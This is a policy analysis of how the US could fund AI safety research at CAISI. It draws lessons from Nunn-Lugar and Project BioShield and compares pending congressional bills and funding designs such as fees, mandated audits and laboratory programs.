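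These are only five foreign cases, and there is no reliable share for Japan. The cases aren't independent, since Canada created its institute after Britain and the United States had created theirs. Britain also differs from the others in several ways at once, including its early summit, its pool of researchers and its lack of a large chip industry asking for subsidies. Because only Britain is far above the rest, these cases can't show how much each difference mattered. That would be much easier to judge if a second government had a large safety institute and a different kind of legislature.

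Britain's arrangement gives supporters of safety research little security, because the institute is a directorate of DSIT and no law requires the government to keep it. DSIT has said it will move research money between programs and give lower priority to those that disappoint. A minister who lost interest could shrink the institute as quickly as Sunak created it, and MPs who objected would have no way to restore the money.

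## Judging proposals to raise safety funding

Congress is slower to act than a British minister, but it has at least twice committed large sums to preventing attacks or accidents. In 1991 it paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, and in 2003 it set aside ten years of funding for defenses against biological attack. Both programs ran into problems that supporters of AI safety funding would want to avoid.

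### How Nunn-Lugar took its money from the defense budget

The Soviet Union had nearly 30,000 nuclear weapons when it began to break apart after a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, proposed spending $1 billion of the American defense budget on aid to the Soviets. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, joined him in trying to add the money to the annual defense bill while the two chambers were negotiating its final text.

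The plan came at a bad time. The economy was weak, and on November 5 Harris Wofford won a Senate election in Pennsylvania after campaigning on health care and other problems at home. Few members wanted to defend aid to an old enemy, and President George H. W. Bush didn't push for it. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan on November 13.

Nunn revived it within two weeks, this time with Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana. They halved the cost and put most of the money toward the weapons. Ashton Carter, a physicist at Harvard, had just finished a study of what could happen to the Soviet arsenal, and he briefed a group of senators. On November 25 the Senate approved the new version 86 to 8. It allowed up to $400 million for securing and destroying weapons and $100 million for transporting humanitarian aid, together about 0.17% of that year's defense budget. The same share of the Defense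 Department's $1.01 trillion for FY2026 would be about $1.7 billion.

But Congress had only let the Pentagon transfer money from other military programs, whose managers did not want to lose it. Spending started slowly, and some of the transfer authority expired before the Pentagon used it. The program's funding became much more secure in FY1994, when Congress appropriated $400 million specifically for it. By then Carter and William Perry, who had helped develop the idea, held senior jobs at the Pentagon. The program received roughly $300 million to $500 million a year for most of the next two decades, and it helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up all the nuclear weapons on their territory by 1996.

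American contractors did much of the work, which gave the program some defenders at home. Congress also watched its purpose closely, and later in the 1990s barred it from building housing for Russian officers and from converting arms factories to civilian use. An AI safety program could copy most of this, but it would have no shrinking stock of warheads by which officials could measure progress.

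### How Project BioShield got ten years of money at once

President George W. Bush proposed Project BioShield in January 2003, a little over a year after someone mailed anthrax spores to senators and news organizations. Drug companies saw no market for a new anthrax vaccine. The government was the only likely customer, and it might lose interest before the vaccine was ready.

Bush asked for permanent authority to spend whatever the purchases cost. Appropriators objected to giving up that much control, so Congress settled on a fixed sum of $5.593 billion, available in stages from FY2004 through FY2013. It appropriated the money in October 2003, more than nine months before it passed the law that set the program's rules. That law let the health department promise to buy a drug up to eight years before it expected delivery. The House passed it 414 to 2 and the Senate 99 to 0.

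The first big contract failed. In November 2004 the government agreed to pay VaxGen, a small company whose AIDS vaccine had not worked, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of anthrax vaccine. VaxGen would get most of the money only on delivery, so it had to finance years of development itself. It missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial, and the government canceled the contract in December 2006. The same month, Congress allowed partial payments before delivery and created an agency that could help pay for development.

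The fund was less secure than it looked, because Congress moved or canceled roughly two-fifths of it over the ten years, mostly to pay for other biodefense and health research. Even so, the advance funding was more generous than the funding that followed. Congress authorized $2.8 billion for FY2014 through FY2018, an average of $560 million a year, but appropriated $255 million for the first of those years.

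Biodefense purchasing also became dependent on one supplier. The New York Times found in 2021 that, for most of the previous decade, the government had spent nearly half of the national medical stockpile's annual budget on Emergent BioSolutions' anthrax vaccines. The stockpile's budget is separate from BioShield's, but any guaranteed buyer runs the same risk. A company that depends on the government's purchases will lobby to continue them, even when the money would be better spent elsewhere.

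A purchase promise would be hard to apply to alignment research. A vaccine has to pass trials and arrive in doses, so both sides can tell when the company has delivered. Nobody can yet write a specification that clear for a method of making AI systems do what people intend. A purchase promise might work for something narrower, such as hardware that reliably reports where an AI chip is.

### Six questions to ask about a proposal

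1. **Does it provide money, or only authorize it?** BioShield's appropriation came first. After 2013, the authorized sum was more than double what the program received in its first year.
2. **Must Congress renew the money every year?** Ten years of advance funding let BioShield sign long contracts. Nunn-Lugar did need annual renewal, and survived because it had strong supporters.
3. **Who would defend it?** Nunn-Lugar had a committee chairman in the Senate and later its own designers inside the Pentagon. Signatures on a letter are weaker support.
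4. **Does any district gain?** Neither program depended on this, but contractors helped both.
5. **Which committee owns it?** Nunn's committee already oversaw the budget that would pay for his program. A sponsor on the wrong committee has to persuade someone else to find the money.
6. **Can a later administration or Congress redirect it?** BioShield lost much of its money this way. Nunn-Lugar had the opposite problem at first, because it depended on taking money from programs that wanted to keep it.

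A proposal doesn't need good answers to all six questions. But one that authorizes money without appropriating it, needs yearly renewal and has no obvious defender will probably leave CAISI's funding about the same.

### What the pending bills would spend

In early December 2026, three bills to regulate the most advanced AI were competing for attention in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares what they would require. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison gives no spending figure for any of the bills. An earlier draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan is much clearer about money.

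| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Money for testing or research |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Government evaluators inside the companies | No sum announced |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Independent organizations | None reported |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D) | Independent organizations | None reported |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Licensed private auditors, plus CAISI | $100 million a year authorized for FY2027–FY2029, plus fees |
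| American Leadership in AI Act | Lieu (D) | CAISI, with companies' consent | $10 million authorized for FY2027 |

**The SAFE AI Act.** The November 19 announcement of the bill's outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes required safety plans, incident reports and civil penalties, but doesn't mention a budget. The sponsors released a full draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities.

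That would take many more people than CAISI has. Suppose the government put 20 evaluators in each of five companies. At about $470,000 per position, the rate implied by CAISI's FY2027 request, they would cost $47 million a year. If CAISI spent its entire current appropriation on evaluators, it could pay for about four per company.

Most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. But the delay could help with the budget. If the bill became law in early 2027, sponsors could ask for the evaluators' money in the FY2028 appropriations before the duties began in mid-2028. A new president would take office only a few months later, in January 2029.

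Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require a license for each advanced model before release. Private organizations would do the testing, so the government would pay mainly for checking their work and deciding on applications. A license requirement does not determine who pays for research into better tests, which the private organizations would also need.

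**The revised FRONTIER Act.** Obernolte introduced the original version in July with five cosponsors, including Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes its requirements for audits, incident reports and risk plans, which are heavier for larger developers. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. The new version has no binding federal safety standards, so it would probably give government testers the least work of the three bills.

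**The Obernolte-Trahan draft.** The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would authorize $100 million a year for three years for CAISI, five times the yearly sum in H.R. 9363. CAISI could keep appropriated money until it was spent, and could pay technical experts up to the vice president's salary.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) compares the $100 million with a "current $15M appropriation," but Congress appropriated only $10 million of that $15 million for FY2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally helps agencies replace old computer systems. The Institute for Progress dates the loan to FY2025 and FY2026. If CAISI has used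 up the loan and gets no replacement, a stopgap budget of $10 million would leave it with a third less money than it had last year.

The draft would also spread the new money thinly across the 27 duties it lists for CAISI's director, an average of less than $4 million a year for each. Some are clearly safety work, such as assessing whether AI could help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon. Others include fighting fraud, listing occupations that need more AI training and promoting the adoption of AI standards in agriculture. The draft reserves none of the $100 million for research, so a director could spend all of it on audits and standards.

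**The smaller bills.** In the U.S. House, Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) would authorize CAISI's existing $10 million for one more year but give it no power to demand information. MeriTalk reports that the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would establish CAISI in law and create AI testbeds for the national laboratories. A version of that bill passed the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024 but went no further, despite sponsors from both parties.

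### How the bills answer the six questions

The Obernolte-Trahan draft is the only one of the four main proposals known to include money for CAISI that doesn't depend on appropriators. It would let the center's director charge large developers and auditors fees to cover its costs, and spend that money "without further appropriation." The $100 million a year is only an authorization, so appropriators would still have to provide the money.

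The section that creates CAISI, including its power to charge fees, would expire three years after the draft became law. Before charging any fees, the director would have to set them through a formal rulemaking, which could easily take a year. The draft would also override some state AI laws for the same three years. Companies that wanted to keep that protection would have to ask Congress for an extension, and CAISI's supporters could insist on renewing the center in the same bill. The three newer bills don't override stronger state laws, so they would give companies no such reason to return to Congress.

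The bills differ in who would defend their funding. MONITOR requires a license before release, so companies would want the government to have enough officials to process applications. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan that would require CAISI to evaluate every advanced model before release, but would let a developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Underfunding CAISI would then not hurt the companies, and the public would probably never notice. Making companies wait for the results avoids that problem, although they might lobby to abolish the wait instead of asking for more testers.

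None of the four main proposals would obviously benefit a particular district, and they divide responsibility among more committees than Nunn had to work with. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that Obernolte and Trahan sit on House Energy and Commerce, which handles many AI matters. Under their draft, CAISI would report to the House Science and Senate Commerce Committees, while its appropriation would still come from the Commerce, Justice, Science subcommittees.

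Party politics could also be a problem. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours, according to DLA Piper, and Democrats will control the House from January. Sponsors of all these bills will have to start again in the new Congress.

A hostile administration could weaken any of the programs from inside. The commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director under the June draft and could block models under the SAFE AI Act. A secretary who distrusted safety testing could leave jobs unfilled or choose easier tests. Congress could make this harder by reserving a minimum sum for named kinds of research and requiring that the results be published.

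### Putting the money in defense or energy laboratories

The proposal most like Nunn-Lugar would fund safety research from the defense budget or through the Energy Department's laboratories. This would win support from laboratory directors, the senators from their states and the Armed Services committees, who have more influence over spending than CAISI's supporters. A sum that is huge relative to NIST's laboratory budget would be a tiny share of the Pentagon's. This approach would best suit research with a security purpose.

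The design would provoke opposition from programs that lose money to it, as Nunn-Lugar's transfers did, and from researchers who want to publish their work. Secrecy makes sense for a test that shows how to build a weapon, but it would keep useful findings about model behavior from universities and smaller companies.

Money for safety could also end up funding capability. After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, the Energy Department needed another way to check that aging warheads were safe and reliable, and one result was a program to build the world's fastest supercomputers. That was a reasonable way to check warheads, but a laboratory funded to test AI could likewise argue that it needs to buy chips and train larger models, and appropriators would find it hard to tell when testing had become an excuse. Congress could limit the share of the money that a laboratory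 may spend on computers and ask an outside group to review what the laboratory learned from them.

### Spreading research centers over many states

The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which has centers in every state, survived two attempts to end it. A safety research program could similarly give grants for centers at universities in many states. University presidents and their senators would then have a reason to defend the program, and the centers could train more of the senior researchers the field lacks.

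Dividing the money among too many centers would weaken the research. If Congress split $50 million a year equally among centers in all 50 states, each would get $1 million, enough for about two positions at CAISI's cost per position. Ten centers with $5 million each could do more serious work, but this would leave out 40 states. As a compromise, Congress could require each center to include partners in several states and let reviewers choose which centers to fund.

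Few outsiders would oppose this design, though other university scientists might object if the money came from NSF's existing budget. The greater danger comes from the recipients, because a university will fight to keep its center even if the center's research is poor. Universities could also relabel ordinary AI projects as "trustworthy AI" to qualify. Fixed terms and open competition for renewal would help, but they would also weaken the political protection that makes the design attractive.

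### Charging fees to developers

Fees would shift the cost from taxpayers to the companies that create the risk. If five developers split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million. That would be almost 4% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold in the Obernolte-Trahan draft, so it would be fairer to charge larger companies more. Developers would object to the cost, and smaller ones might say that the fees protected the largest companies from competition.

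The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies to review their products since 1992. Companies accepted the fees because the agency promised to hire more reviewers and decide faster, and it did. They now defend the program when it comes up for renewal every five years, but they also negotiate the review deadlines with the agency. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed the finding. Companies paying CAISI would have the same interest in speed, and might oppose spending their fees on research that could delay their next model.

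Congress can divert fees too. For years it barred the patent office from spending hundreds of millions of dollars that the office had collected from applicants. The June draft would avoid this by putting fees in a separate account that CAISI could use without a new vote. It also limits fees to the center's costs, which would stop officials from using them as a general tax on AI. The fees could pay for basic alignment research only if the director read the center's duties broadly enough.

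### Making companies pay for the tests

Congress could also leave CAISI's budget unchanged and require developers to hire outside testers. The June draft would require each large developer to retain a licensed auditor and undergo an audit at least twice a year. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration's Super Intelligence Force has already set a December 31 deadline for leading developers to hire outside safety auditors.

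Mandatory audits would give auditors a guaranteed market and a reason to defend the rules. They would also provoke opposition from developers, who would have to pay for the audits and open their records. Auditors also have a reason to please the company that hires them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The draft tries to prevent this by requiring auditors to be independent of the AI industry and letting CAISI revoke their licenses, but each developer would still hire its own auditor.

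There is good evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid matters. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with pollution audits of 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid its auditor. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories in the group cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each mattered. AI audits are also much harder to recheck than readings of chimney smoke.

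Congress could combine the two private-money designs by collecting fees from developers into a fund, having CAISI assign the auditors, and paying them from that fund. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a simpler alternative, which is for the government to do the testing. With only about five leading developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, provided that Congress paid for them.

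Either arrangement would mainly pay for tests of particular models. A developer gains little from paying for alignment research that its competitors can use for free, and an auditor on a six-month schedule has no time for it. Congress would still have to fund that research separately or reserve a share of the fees for it by law.
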